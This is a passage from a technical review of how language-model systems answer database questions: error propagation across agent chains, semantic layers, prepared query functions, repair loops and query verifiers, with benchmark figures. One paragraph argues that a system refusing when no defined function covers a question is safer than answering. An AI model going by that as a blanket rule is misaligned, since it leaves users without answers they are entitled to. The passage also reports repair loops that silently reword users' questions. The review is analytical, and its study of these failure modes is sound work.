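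Singh and Pawar falsified 346 figures in the researcher's output, mostly by raising or lowering amounts by 15% to 40%. In their illustration, Boeing's cost of sales becomes $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% increase from it, and the writer describes rising costs and blames the supply chain. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the source documents, then looked for suspicious claims in the output of each agent. A program also compared the numbers with the correct ones:

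| Output of | GPT-4o found the error | Program found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Part of the fall probably comes from figures that the agents dropped. In a separate run of the same chain with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96.8% of the falsified figures appeared in the researcher's text but only 60.7% in the final report. An auditor can't find a dropped figure, although a conclusion drawn from it may remain. Singh and Pawar say that 23.7% of the errors survived to the end without either method finding them, but the agents may have dropped some of those errors before the end.

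The same thing can happen to the shop's report. Anyone with access to the database can check "Revenue from German customers was 400 euros" with one query. If a later step turns it into "Germany has become as important to the shop as France", a reader has to work out which figures the claim is based on before checking it.

Singh and Pawar use a Markov model, which assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The states are the forms that an error takes: a raw figure, a derived figure, a sentence in a report and a sentence that the reviewer has approved. They put an automatic check at each of the three handovers and found that 24.6% of errors escaped the first, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third. Multiplying these shares gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to numbers that the check didn't recognise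 because agents had rounded them or written them in another form.

The combined results suggest a bigger problem with the multiplication. If the three checks had missed errors independently, together they would have caught 89.4% of them. They caught 76.9%, and the check after the researcher caught 75.4% on its own. The other two caught only about five of the roughly 85 errors it missed. All three compared numbers in the same way, so they usually missed the same errors.

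Checking at every handover left 16.2% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58.4% after a single check at the end and 60.7% without any check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the final check could flag an error but no later agent could correct it. The checks also compared figures with reference values, which a system answering new questions about a database doesn't have. It still makes sense to compare a figure with the query result before another step changes the figure.

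### A system measured at every stage

The most detailed measurement for a database comes from Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*. They built two versions of a system that answers questions about 8.6 million crime reports from Chicago. Both use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The simple version writes a query, runs it and has the model summarise the result. The full version adds a filter that rejects irrelevant questions. It also tests each query with `EXPLAIN`, a PostgreSQL command that plans a query without running it. If the test fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

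Each version answered 96 questions five times with each of four sets of instructions. The shortest was one sentence, and the others added rules about the database and then worked examples. The examples made little difference to how many results were correct, so the table shows the one-sentence instructions and the rules:

| Version | Instructions | Query ran | Result correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one sentence | 67.1% | 62.1% |
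| Full | one sentence | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Simple | with rules | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| Full | with rules | 91.7% | 86.2% |

A result counted as correct if it matched the reference query's result or if Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as a judge, accepted it as equivalent. No person checked the judge's decisions, which accounted for 12 of the 85.5 points of overall accuracy.

With the one-sentence instructions, a third of the simple version's queries failed, mostly because the column names are in capitals and PostgreSQL reads names as lower case unless they are in quotation marks. The full version made such mistakes as often, but it could try again. Over all its runs, 160 queries failed the `EXPLAIN` test, and a later attempt passed in every case.

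Rao and colleagues don't report how many of the 160 repaired queries returned the right result. Of these queries, 146 came from the one-sentence instructions, and the full version produced 32 wrong results in those runs. Even if all 32 came from repaired queries, the other 114 repaired queries (78%) were correct. The repairs probably worked so often because a missing quotation mark doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the question.

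The rules removed nearly all of these failures before any repair. Only 14 of the full version's 1,320 queries then failed the test, so the repair step had little left to fix. The filter, however, still rejected 8 of the 96 questions in every run, although all 96 were valid, because it accepts a question only if it contains a phrase from one list and a word from another. It rejected "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" because neither "which" nor "highest" was on the list of phrases. The full version could therefore never score above 91.7%, and once the instructions were good, the simple version beat it.

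The two versions differ in two components, and Rao and colleagues didn't test a version with only one of them, so it is unclear how much better a system with the repair step and no filter would have done. All versions also made silent errors, which the repair step can't catch, on four to six questions per run. In one case the model reported 23 districts without homicides, but the reference query found 4.

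Summarizing the query result was a separate source of error. Rao and colleagues looked at 849 answers for which the query had returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399 of them (47%) repeated the number exactly. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806.

The 47% is an average over two very different periods. The researchers tested the simple version first, and only about 20% of answers copied the number exactly until partway through the tests of the full version. The rate then jumped to 100% and stayed there for the remaining 289 answers. The researchers hadn't changed their code. They suspect that the company hosting the model changed how it ran the model, but couldn't confirm it. The full version's better summaries therefore aren't evidence that its design is better.

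In the formula, this changes a while q stays roughly constant. If 92% of the query results are right and r is 0, about 18% of answers to such questions are exactly right when the model copies 20% of the numbers correctly, and 92% are when it copies all of them correctly. Scoring only the queries would not have shown the difference. The number in the arrests example is off by less than 0.01%, which few readers would mind, but a wrong digit would make an account number useless. Having a program insert the number into the sentence could prevent such errors.

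### Correcting one stage at a time

To find out where a system loses accuracy, researchers can correct one stage, leave the rest alone and run the system again. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a definition for this kind of test, which he applies to the stages inside a language model. A system is sensitive to a change at stage j if

Δj = (error rate without the change) − (error rate with the change)

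differs from zero. Boman stresses that a positive value shows only that the change helps. It doesn't show that stage j is the only cause, because the stages interact.

The shop example shows how misleading single corrections can be. Suppose a query has two mistakes, 'Germany' for 'DE' and no condition on completed orders:

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| none | null |
| only 'DE' | 350 |
| only the status condition | null |
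| both | 300 |

Neither correction alone produces the right answer, so each has a Δ of zero for this question, although both mistakes matter. A correction can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. As described earlier, the needless join to `shipments` can hide a missing status condition, so the query returns the right answer, 300, by luck. Removing only the join would then change the answer to 350.

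Different corrections can also fix the same mistake. If the only mistake is the missing status condition, a person could edit the query, add the definition of revenue to the schema or rewrite the question. Each yields 300, so none proves where the mistake began.

Experiments on other tasks show that the obvious place to intervene may be the wrong one. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into a chain of four model calls, each of which received only the output of the one before. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, solved 15.0% of the problems in one test set this way. It solved 55.5% when every call could also read the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call. The loss came mainly from calls that passed on the quantities in a problem but not the relationships between them.

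Bu and colleagues then took a chain with one such lossy handover and gave the original problem back to one call at a time. The chain's accuracy was 25.0 points lower than that of a version in which every call had the problem. Restoring the problem to the call just after the handover recovered 23.5 of those points, while restoring it to the call just before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Restoring it after the handover worked better on all seven models tested, since the earlier call still had the information that the later one lacked.

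They also tried to use the types of handover and call to predict which call would perform worse. The rule failed when they tested it on new chains, with predictions fixed in advance. They now recommend measuring each stage. For databases, the closest equivalent of a lossy handover is passing the answering model a result without the query that produced it.

Comparing the outputs of the stages can also point to the wrong one, because a fault often does its greatest visible damage further on. Yu, Lu and colleagues disabled the role of one agent in a system and tried to find it from the agents' outputs. Picking the agent whose output had deteriorated most identified the right one 43% of the time. They did better by calculating how much of each agent's decline was unexplained:

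unexplained decline = own decline − weighted sum of the declines of the agents that feed it

The researchers estimated the weights from earlier runs. Picking the agent with the largest unexplained decline was right 77% of the time. In the shop example, the step that computes the 50% share has a wrong output, but the 400 it received fully explains the error. Its unexplained decline is therefore zero, and the method points to the query instead. When the researchers used this method to choose one agent and restored its instructions, accuracy rose from 0.17 to about 0.31, nearly the intact system's 0.32, though even the intact system was wrong about two thirds of the time.

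### Where the failures of data agents begin

A person who gets the reply "Revenue from German customers in 2025 was 350 euros" can't tell from it what went wrong. All of the following would produce it:

| Origin | What would fix it |
|---|---|
| The query has no status condition | a corrected query |
| Nobody told the model what counts as revenue | a definition in the schema |
| The shop recorded the cancellation of order 103 late | newer data |
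| The query returned 300 and the model miscopied it | a better summary |

An unhelpful reply is just as hard to trace to its cause. When the keyword filter in the Chicago system blocked a question, the system told the user that the question was out of scope, even though the database held the data.

To get at the origins, researchers have to read the full record of an agent's steps. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSpace*, did this for a benchmark of 410 tasks. In each task the agent gets a question and a folder of databases, spreadsheets, long documents and sometimes videos, and it has to return a complete table. The best of six models, Grok 4.5 from xAI, solved 66.3% of the tasks. Li and colleagues traced 136 of its failures to the stage where they began:

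| Stage | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out the answer table | 71 | 52% |
| Understanding the request | 31 | 23% |
| Extracting values and matching them to their meaning | 21 | 15% |
| Choosing the source | 3 | 2% |
| Computing, or ending the run properly | 10 | 7% |

In 60 of the 71 cases at the top of the table, the agent had the data it needed but added or left out columns. *DataSpace* marks a table with an extra column as wrong, as Sarı's strict comparison did. A person might have accepted many of these tables, so the 52% partly reflects the scoring.

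In these records, the visible symptom is also a poor guide to where the error began. In 74 failures the table had the wrong number of columns. Of these, 58 began when the agent wrote out the answer, and 16 began earlier, for example when the agent misread the request. In 13 failures the agent returned no table. Only five of these were purely failures to finish. In the other eight, the agent had already misread something or made a mistake in extracting or calculating.

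The software around the model also affects its accuracy. Li and colleagues ran another model, MiMo-V2.5, in five agent programs, and its accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 46.3%. It would be premature to blame the model for a failure in a log if the same model succeeds in a different program.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* by Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions on 17 datasets. Each question needs data from at least two databases, and the data is deliberately messy. For example, the same book might have the identifier bid_123 in one database and bref_123 in another, so an agent that joins the tables without converting the identifiers finds no matches. The best agent was correct on 57% of attempts. Ma and colleagues attribute 90% of the wrong answers to a bad plan or a faulty implementation of it, and few to choosing the wrong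 data.

Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from their scoring rules. The Data Agent Benchmark accepts a reply that contains the right answer, even if it also contains something wrong, so replies with the extra columns that caused many failures in *DataSpace* would usually pass. When a benchmark accepts extra output, few failures come from formatting and most come from mistakes in planning or calculation.

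In both studies, agents rarely chose the wrong source, but this may not hold at large companies. The typical *DataSpace* folder has 20 files, and 15 of the 17 datasets in the Data Agent Benchmark have at most six tables. An agent that must choose between several revenue tables in a collection of thousands of tables has many more chances to pick the wrong one.

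## Preventing and repairing wrong queries

A system can give the model better information before it writes a query, or it can try to repair the query afterwards. Many silent errors, like the shop's missing status condition, require better information, because rereading the query won't reveal a fact the model was never given.

### Writing the definitions down

A semantic layer is a maintained set of such facts: how to calculate each business figure, how to join the tables, and what the codes in the columns mean. For the shop, three lines would cover the silent errors described so far:

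- Revenue is the sum of `amount` over completed orders.
- `country` holds two-letter codes, such as DE for Germany.
- Do not join `shipments` when adding up money.

A company can keep these lines in a document that the model reads along with the schema. The model still writes the SQL, so it can fail to follow them. A company can also write the definitions as code. The model then chooses a measure, such as revenue, and filters, such as a country and a year, and a program turns that choice into SQL. The program adds the status condition, so the model can't leave it out, but the model could still choose 'Germany' as the country unless the program checks the value.

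Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the document form. They work for Cube, a company that sells the code form. Their benchmark has 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables. Three models answered every question twice, once with only the table definitions and once with a document of about 9,000 characters added. The models had one attempt each time, with no tools and no chance to correct errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the results matched those of the reference queries, allowing for harmless differences such as a percentage in place of a decimal. The researchers excluded one question because its reference query needed too much memory.

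| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The last column counts questions that the model got right without the document and wrong with it. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model doesn't write the same query every time, but the gains are far too large to be explained that way. The document also mattered more than the choice of model. The three models were within five points of each other in both conditions, a gap too small to measure with 99 questions.

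Most of the gains came from a few facts about the data. The inventory table has a row for every product, store and day, and without the document the models often added up the stock for all the days, which made stock levels about a thousand times too high. The data ends in December 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that counted back from today returned nothing. One promotion code means "no discount", and "sales" on its own means online sales.

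Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Many of the failed questions needed percentiles, correlations or standard deviations, which the document didn't define. Others needed long queries with many steps, and a few had ambiguous wording. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect that a longer document would fix these failures, but they didn't test one. Their document may also suit the questions unusually well, because its author knew the database, though not the final wording of the questions. They mention that an agent with equivalent knowledge and access to tools did no better than a model given only the schema. They give no details, so it's unclear whether the agent failed to look up the definitions or failed to apply them.

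People need the definitions too. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite tests that BIRD's makers ran on people and GPT-4 with and without the written hints. Without the hints, the human score fell from the 92.96% mentioned earlier to 72.37%, and GPT-4's fell from 54.89% to 34.88%, a loss of about 20 points in each case.

For the code form, they cite a test on an insurance database by dbt Labs, which also sells semantic layers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.0% of the questions correctly when it wrote SQL and 98.2% through the semantic layer. The failures through the semantic layer were mostly refusals, while those with SQL were wrong numbers presented confidently.

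In a large company, a program has to choose which definitions and table descriptions to give the model. Agrawal and Indukuri (2026), in *Schema-First Retrieval*, built a search over tables, columns, business definitions, joins and past queries, and gave the model only the best matches. On 96 BIRD questions, queries that failed to run fell from 15 to 6. Correct results rose only from 33 to 35, which could easily be chance. Eight of the nine avoided failures concerned names, such as a column called `County Name` that needs quotation marks because of the space. Most of the queries that no longer failed evidently still returned the wrong result.

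### Prepared query functions

An organisation can go further and stop the model from writing SQL. Experts write and test a query for each common request, leave blanks for the details, and offer it to the model as a function. The shop might have `revenue(country, year)`, which contains the correct query from this report's example. The model only has to choose this function and fill in DE and 2025.

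de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval*, built such a system at Ontario Power Generation, which runs nuclear power stations in Canada. The plants' databases have grown through decades of small changes, and most of the staff who use them can't check SQL. A main agent passes each question to an agent for one subject, such as work orders, and that agent picks a function. The software checks that each value has the right type before the query runs. If the chosen agent finds nothing, the main agent can try another, up to a limit.

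De Costa and colleagues compared a system that used functions with one that wrote its own SQL, with the help of similar example queries and a check on table and column names. Both used GPT-4o. Experts at the company scored the answers from 0 (completely wrong) to 5 (as good as a colleague's answer). The system that used functions scored clearly higher, and the one that wrote SQL often gave entirely wrong answers. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper doesn't report how many questions were used.

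Automatic scoring by a language model gave the two systems nearly equal scores. For faithfulness, which measures whether the answer agrees with the query result, the functions scored 4.40 and the generated SQL 4.36. De Costa and colleagues explain that such scores also reward a system that finds no data and accurately reports that. An answer that faithfully repeated a wrong result would also score well.

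The functions limit which questions the system can answer. For example, a technician might ask how many bearings are in stock for a certain machine. The stock function needs a part number, which another function could find from the machine's number, but the system couldn't use one function's result as input to the next. Staff also have to write a function for every new kind of request, though a text-to-SQL tool can draft it for experts to check. A large library also causes errors, because models choose less reliably among many functions. De Costa and colleagues cite research that places this decline at around 20 to 25 functions.

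The more the experts fix in advance, the fewer questions the system can answer:

| Measure | Who writes the SQL | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Document beside the schema | the model | any question the data can answer |
| Semantic layer as code | a program, from the model's choices | combinations of the defined measures and filters |
| Prepared functions | experts, in advance | requests that match a function |

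When no function or defined measure covers a question, the system should refuse to answer, which is safer than giving a wrong figure. But users who get too many refusals may go back to a tool that writes free-form SQL. An organisation could use functions for its official figures and generated queries for everything else, provided that each reply shows which one produced the number.

### The repair loop

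A system that lets the model write SQL can react to what the database returns. The basic repair loop works like this:

1. Run the query, or do a dry run.
2. If the database accepts it, stop.
3. Otherwise give the model the question, the schema, the failed query and the error message, and ask for a new query.
4. Go back to step 1, and give up after a fixed number of tries.

A dry run, like the `EXPLAIN` test in the Chicago study described earlier, catches wrong names and syntax errors with very little computation, even on huge tables. It misses errors that arise only when the query is executed, such as division by zero.

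The error message often contains most of the answer. In an example from Ijaz (2026), in *SQL Query Engine*, PostgreSQL reports that the column `order_date` does not exist and suggests `orders.order_timestamp`. In the shop, the loop has the following effect:

| Faulty shop query | Database returns | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| `customers.nation` | error message | asks for a new query |
| 'Germany' for 'DE' | null | stops |
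| no status condition | 350 | stops |
| extra join to `shipments` | 400 | stops |

The loop reacts only to visible errors, such as a query that fails to run, so how much it helps depends on how many of a model's errors are visible. In the Chicago study, all 160 queries that failed the dry run passed it after a rewrite, and accuracy with the shortest instructions rose a good deal. In *ErrorLLM*, however, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only about 3% of the wrong queries GPT-4o wrote for BIRD failed to run, and a loop driven by execution results raised accuracy only from 55.87% to 56.65%.

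Graph databases usually give the repair loop even fewer error messages, because most wrong Cypher queries run without an error, as *CypherGuard* showed in its test of GPT-5.4 mini. *VeriCypher*, a study of Cypher queries, found that feedback fixes local faults better than faults of meaning.

### Null and empty results

A null or an empty table is a weaker sign of trouble than an error message, but some systems treat it as a reason to try again. Ijaz's system accepts a query only if it runs and returns at least one row. Otherwise the model gets the query, any error message and up to three rows of the result, and rewrites the query, up to five times. In the shop, a query that lists the orders of customers in 'Germany' returns no rows, so the model has to rewrite it. A query that totals those orders returns one row containing a null, so the system accepts it.

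*MCI-SQL* distinguishes four outcomes and gives the model different advice for each:

| Outcome | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Error | the database's message |
| Null | advice to reconsider the columns and the logic, and not simply to filter out the nulls |
| No rows, or a count of 0 | advice to check how the column stores the value, try a looser match and check the joins |
| Any other result | the first rows, from which it decides what to do next |

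The shop's query is a sum, so it returns null rather than an empty result, and the model gets the advice about columns and logic. The advice for an empty result would fit the 'Germany' error. One example in *MCI-SQL* is a school's charter number that the query writes as '40' and the database stores as '0040'. The model might still find the error, since it can look at the stored values.

With GPT-4o on BIRD's development set of 1,534 questions, this correction step raised the accuracy of a single query from 69.36% to 71.05%, or about 26 questions. The whole system takes about 92 seconds and costs about 10 cents per question, and it spends most of that time writing and correcting the query. Accuracy was lowest on the questions that took the most rounds, probably because they were the hardest.

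A system can also check the stored values before it writes the final query. In *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026), the model first runs up to five small queries and records what each one shows. In the paper's example, a question about customers in California leads the model to list some values of the `state` column, which shows that the database stores "CA". The same step would prevent the 'Germany' error in the shop. Checking the `status` column would show that some orders were cancelled. That might lead the model to consider whether to count them, but the column doesn't show whether the accountants do.

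After the model writes the query, a program checks it against simple rules triggered by words in the question. If the question contains "top 3", for example, the query must sort its rows and keep only three. If the query breaks a rule, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again, up to five times. The queries that return 350 and 400 would pass, because both contain the right year and a sum, and no rule concerns order status.

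On BIRD's development set, GPT-4o scored 52.22% with a plain prompt and 65.12% with this system. Removing the preliminary queries lowered the system's score to 62.13%, and removing the repair step lowered it to 61.80%, so each part adds about three points when the other is present. The rest of the 12.9-point gain must come from improvements that either part can make alone, or from other differences between the system and the plain prompt, such as the instructions.

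Tian and Zhang also replaced the rules with a language model that judged the query, and the score fell to 59.13%. That is lower than the score with no repair, so the judge's advice made the results worse overall. The method also needs a reasonably capable model. With the very small Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy fell from 13.10% to 11.08%.

### Errors in queries that return data

To repair the queries that return 350 and 400, a system has to flag them as possibly wrong even though their results look normal. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) collects 14 signs that a query may be wrong. Programs check for some of them using the database, such as a condition that matches no rows or a join to more tables than the query needs. A language model checks for the others by comparing the query with the question and any written hint.

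Checking for unneeded tables would flag the shop's join to `shipments`. The model could notice the missing status condition only if a hint mentioned completed orders, since the query would then be ignoring the hint.

Each of these signs is often wrong. For instance, the unneeded-table sign was right for only 62% of the MAC-SQL queries it flagged, partly because an extra join can leave the result unchanged. Gong and colleagues therefore combine the signs. They estimate each sign's reliability from how the signs agree and disagree across many queries, without knowing which queries are correct, and train a classifier on the combined labels. When the classifier flags a query as probably wrong, a model fixes the most serious problem first, and the checks run again. Finally, a model picks whichever of the original and revised queries better matches the question.

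They applied the method to BIRD queries from four systems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role. For comparison, they had the model simply review and correct each query.

| System that wrote the queries | Accuracy before | Simple review: fixed / broken | SQLens: fixed / broken | Accuracy with SQLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 59.07% | 22 / 21 | 66 / 16 | 62.54% |
| DIN-SQL | 39.49% | 233 / 24 | 303 / 20 | 59.99% |
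| MAC-SQL | 60.04% | 39 / 27 | 78 / 18 | 64.03% |
| CHESS | 67.91% | 23 / 11 | 40 / 12 | 69.74% |

With the plain prompt, simple review fixed 22 queries and broke 21, a net gain of one. DIN-SQL gained 20 points, mostly because its initial queries were so poor in this test. The other three systems gained between 1.8 and 4.0 points.

Hong and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to identify which of 12 types of error, if any, a query contains. They made some of the training examples by inserting known mistakes into correct queries, such as a status of 'Complete' where the column holds 'Completed'. The others were wrong queries that models had generated, labelled by another language model. When the trained model detects an error, GPT-4o locates it and rewrites the query. Otherwise, the query stays as it is.

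On BIRD's development set, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's queries from 55.87% to 66.23%. The real mistakes were much more useful for training than the artificial ones, presumably because models make mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for. Leaving out the real mistakes lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, while leaving out the artificial ones lowered it by 1.0.

### When repair breaks correct queries

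Repair becomes riskier as the original queries get better. Hong and colleagues applied several repair methods, all using GPT-4o, to queries from GPT-4o itself and to the better queries from OpenSearch-SQL:

| Repair method | GPT-4o's queries | OpenSearch-SQL's queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.87% | 71.38% |
| Model reviews the query | 58.21% | 61.28% |
| SQLFixAgent | 58.74% | 68.77% |
| SHARE | 64.14% | 66.10% |
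| ErrorLLM | 66.23% | 72.29% |

Every method improved the weaker queries, and all but ErrorLLM made the stronger ones worse. The model's own review lowered the score by ten points. Models tend to change a query when asked to correct it, whether or not it contains an error.

Repair is especially likely to break correct queries with empty results, because some systems push the model to loosen them. If the shop had no German orders in 2025, the model might drop the year from the query and give the user German orders from 2024.

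Ijaz measured this on 437 BIRD questions that a program had converted from SQLite to PostgreSQL, without the hints:

| Model | No repair | One try | Up to five tries | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.7% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 42.6% | 49.0% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.1% | 34.3% | 40.5% | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.7% | 41.6% | 39.4% | 17 |

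The last column counts questions that the model answered correctly without repair but incorrectly with up to five repair attempts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best case, the repair loop gained about 39 correct answers and lost 19. A single repair attempt lowered the accuracy of four of the five models.

Ijaz attributes the losses to the loop rewriting correct queries that returned no rows, because it never rewrites a query that returns rows. Some losses may also be due to chance, since the models wrote new queries for each setting. The harm would be smaller on a database where correct results are rarely empty. Repair also raised Qwen3-32B's average answer time from 7 seconds to 36.

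Even when an empty result is wrong, the first non-empty one may be wrong too. Gong and colleagues give the example of a question about how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The generated query writes the branch name with a lowercase j, searches for 'Female' where the column holds 'F', and joins the tables on the wrong columns. It returns 0 instead of 26. Correcting the two values but not the join changes the result to 23, and a loop that checks only for zeros and empty tables would stop there.

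Ijaz's loop also lets the model reword the user's question to fit the database, and it uses the new wording in later tries. A later query could then match the new wording but answer a question the user didn't ask.

Several safeguards reduce the damage:

- **Leave working queries alone.** Ijaz's loop returns a query as soon as it produces rows. This protects correct queries with data and, unfortunately, the ones that return 350 and 400.
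- **Keep the best earlier result.** If the tries run out, the loop returns the best result so far instead of the latest. That can't save a correct empty result, because the loop counts an empty result as a failure.
- **Let a model choose between old and new.** In SQLens, this final choice saved up to three correct queries per system but also threw away up to six good repairs. With the plain prompt the net gain was 50 questions with the choice and 53 without it.
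- **Find out why a result is empty.** SQLens checks whether a single condition matches no rows. The queries it flagged this way were wrong in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the system that wrote them. In the shop, no customer has the country 'Germany', which is good evidence of an error. If customers with 'DE' exist and simply bought nothing, the empty result is believable.

Whether repair pays off overall depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of queries that are correct before repair, f the share of wrong queries that the repair fixes, and b the share of correct queries that it breaks. The change in accuracy is then

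gain = (1 − q)·f − q·b.

This is a simpler form of a formula by Hong and colleagues. For GPT-4o's queries, their detector found 516 of the 677 wrong ones, and rewriting fixed 54% of those, so f is about 0.41. It also raised a false alarm on about 128 of the 857 correct queries. Given the overall gain, rewriting must have broken about 119 of them, so b is about 0.14. If both rates stayed the same for better systems, the gain would shrink and then turn negative:

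| Correct before repair (q) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 55.9% | +10.4 points |
| 71.4% | +1.8 points |
| 80% | −2.9 points |
| 90% | −8.4 points |

The second row matches OpenSearch-SQL's starting accuracy, where the measured gain was 0.9 points, so the estimate is a little high. The gain reaches zero when q = f / (f + b), which is about 75% here. SQLens fixed 8% of the wrong CHESS queries and broke just over 1% of the correct ones, so its gain would reach zero at about 88%. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 87.8% of the BIRD questions in Sarı's November 2026 test. The methods might do better if a current model rewrote the queries, but there are now far more correct queries to break than wrong ones to fix.

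Repair from error messages doesn't have this limit. A query that the database rejects is nearly always wrong, so b stays close to 0 however good the model is. The gain is small because f is small, but repairing only the queries that return errors is unlikely to make a good system worse.

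## Checking whether a query means what was asked

A repair loop triggered only by error messages doesn't catch the shop queries that return 350 and 400. To catch them, a system has to compare the query with the question. It has to do this without a reference query, because a user's new question doesn't come with one. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects queries this way. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct queries it rejects. The two rates have to be read together, because a verifier that accepts every query has a false rejection rate of zero but catches no wrong queries.

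### Three verifiers

Alrashed and colleagues compared three verifiers, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each makes fresh calls to the model, with no record of how the query was generated, because a model that reviews its own reasoning tends to overlook the flaws in it.

Direct critique is the simplest. The model gets the question, the schema and the query, and answers whether the query is correct.

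Round-trip critique translates the query back into ordinary language:

1. One call gets the query and the schema, but not the question, and writes the question that the query would answer.
2. Another call compares this question with the user's and scores the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent).
3. The verifier accepts the query if the score is 4 or 5.

The first call doesn't get the user's question because a model given the question could easily describe the query that should have been written instead of the actual one. For the shop query that returns 350, the back-translation might be "What was the total value of orders from German customers in 2025?" This is close enough to a question about revenue that the query would probably pass the check. The query that returns 400 fails the check only if the model detects that the join to `shipments` counts some orders twice.

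Synthetic execution tests the query the way a programmer tests code:

1. The model invents a plausible answer to the question.
2. It builds a tiny database in which that answer is correct.
3. The software runs the query on this database.
4. The verifier accepts the query if the result equals the expected answer.

In a variant, the model invents the data first and then works out the answer by reading it. Both versions rely on the idea that a model can more easily read an answer from a few rows than write flawless SQL. The real tables are unsuitable because they are often too large for the model to read, and a random sample of rows may contain nothing relevant.

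Suppose the model invents one German customer with one completed order of 100 euros in 2025. The faulty query with the join to `shipments` then does the following:

| Parcels for the invented order | Expected answer | Query returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | accept |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | reject |
| none | 100 | null | reject |

The test exposes the error only if the invented order has two parcels or none. Alrashed and colleagues ask the model for several tests per question to make such cases more likely, but this doesn't guarantee that every important case appears.

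The missing status condition is harder to catch. The model would also have to generate a cancelled order, say of 50 euros, and leave it out of the expected answer. If nobody has told the model that revenue means completed orders, it may well set the expected answer to 150. The faulty query then returns 150 and passes, while the correct query returns 100 and fails.

*SynSQL* (2026) uses invented databases to score ten text-to-SQL systems without reference queries. In the evaluation, models sometimes broke the schema's rules or misread the question when inventing data for complex schemas.

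### Error rates and cost

To measure the verifiers, Alrashed and colleagues needed wrong queries that look plausible, so they had a strong text-to-SQL system write queries for questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on databases from the data-science site Kaggle. They labelled each generated query correct or wrong by execution accuracy, and labelled all the reference queries correct. By this standard, 27% of the generated queries were wrong.

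| Verifier | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| Round trip and synthetic execution must both accept | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |
| Any one of the three may accept | 91.4% | 1.2% |

Each verifier on its own accepts more than half of the wrong queries. The paper's headline figure, that verification flags 64% of errors, comes from requiring all three verifiers to accept a query. That rule also rejects nearly a third of the queries labelled correct.

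A direct critique takes one model call and about 8 seconds. A round trip takes two calls and 41 seconds, and synthetic execution takes two calls and 51 seconds. Running all three in turn takes five calls and about 100 seconds, a long wait for someone who asked for one number. Running them at the same time would cut the wait to about 51 seconds, the time the slowest one takes.

Alrashed and colleagues read 40 cases in which a query was checked with both the round trip and synthetic execution. Most of the wrong queries that passed either had sensible tables and conditions but left out a requested column, or had conditions that were too loose, such as `OR` in place of `AND`. Several correct queries failed because they took an unexpected approach, such as taking the maximum of a column where the reference query sorts the rows and keeps the first.

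Combining verifiers helps most if they make different mistakes. If two verifiers err independently, the chance that both accept a wrong query is the product of their rates of accepting wrong queries. For the round trip and synthetic execution, that is 0.658 × 0.595, or 39%, and the measured figure is 40.2%. For correct queries, Alrashed and colleagues calculated that at least one of the two would reject 30.0% if their errors were independent, and the measured figure is 30.5%.

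That is a better result than in the chain of financial agents described earlier, where three checks mostly missed the same errors. Direct critique and the round trip overlap more. If they were independent, 51% of wrong queries would pass both, but 60.3% do, presumably because both judge the query by reading it, while synthetic execution runs it.

The published rates are slightly inconsistent. Requiring both direct critique and synthetic execution to accept a query rejects 25.0% of correct queries, but their separate rejection rates add up to only 23.1%. The researchers may have used slightly different settings for the combinations, so a gap of a point or two isn't meaningful.

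### What is left after the rejections

A system can withhold every answer whose query the verifier rejects. With synthetic execution on BIRD, where 41.3% of the generated queries were wrong, the verifier accepted 56.7% of the wrong queries and rejected 28.6% of the correct ones. For 1,000 questions this gives:

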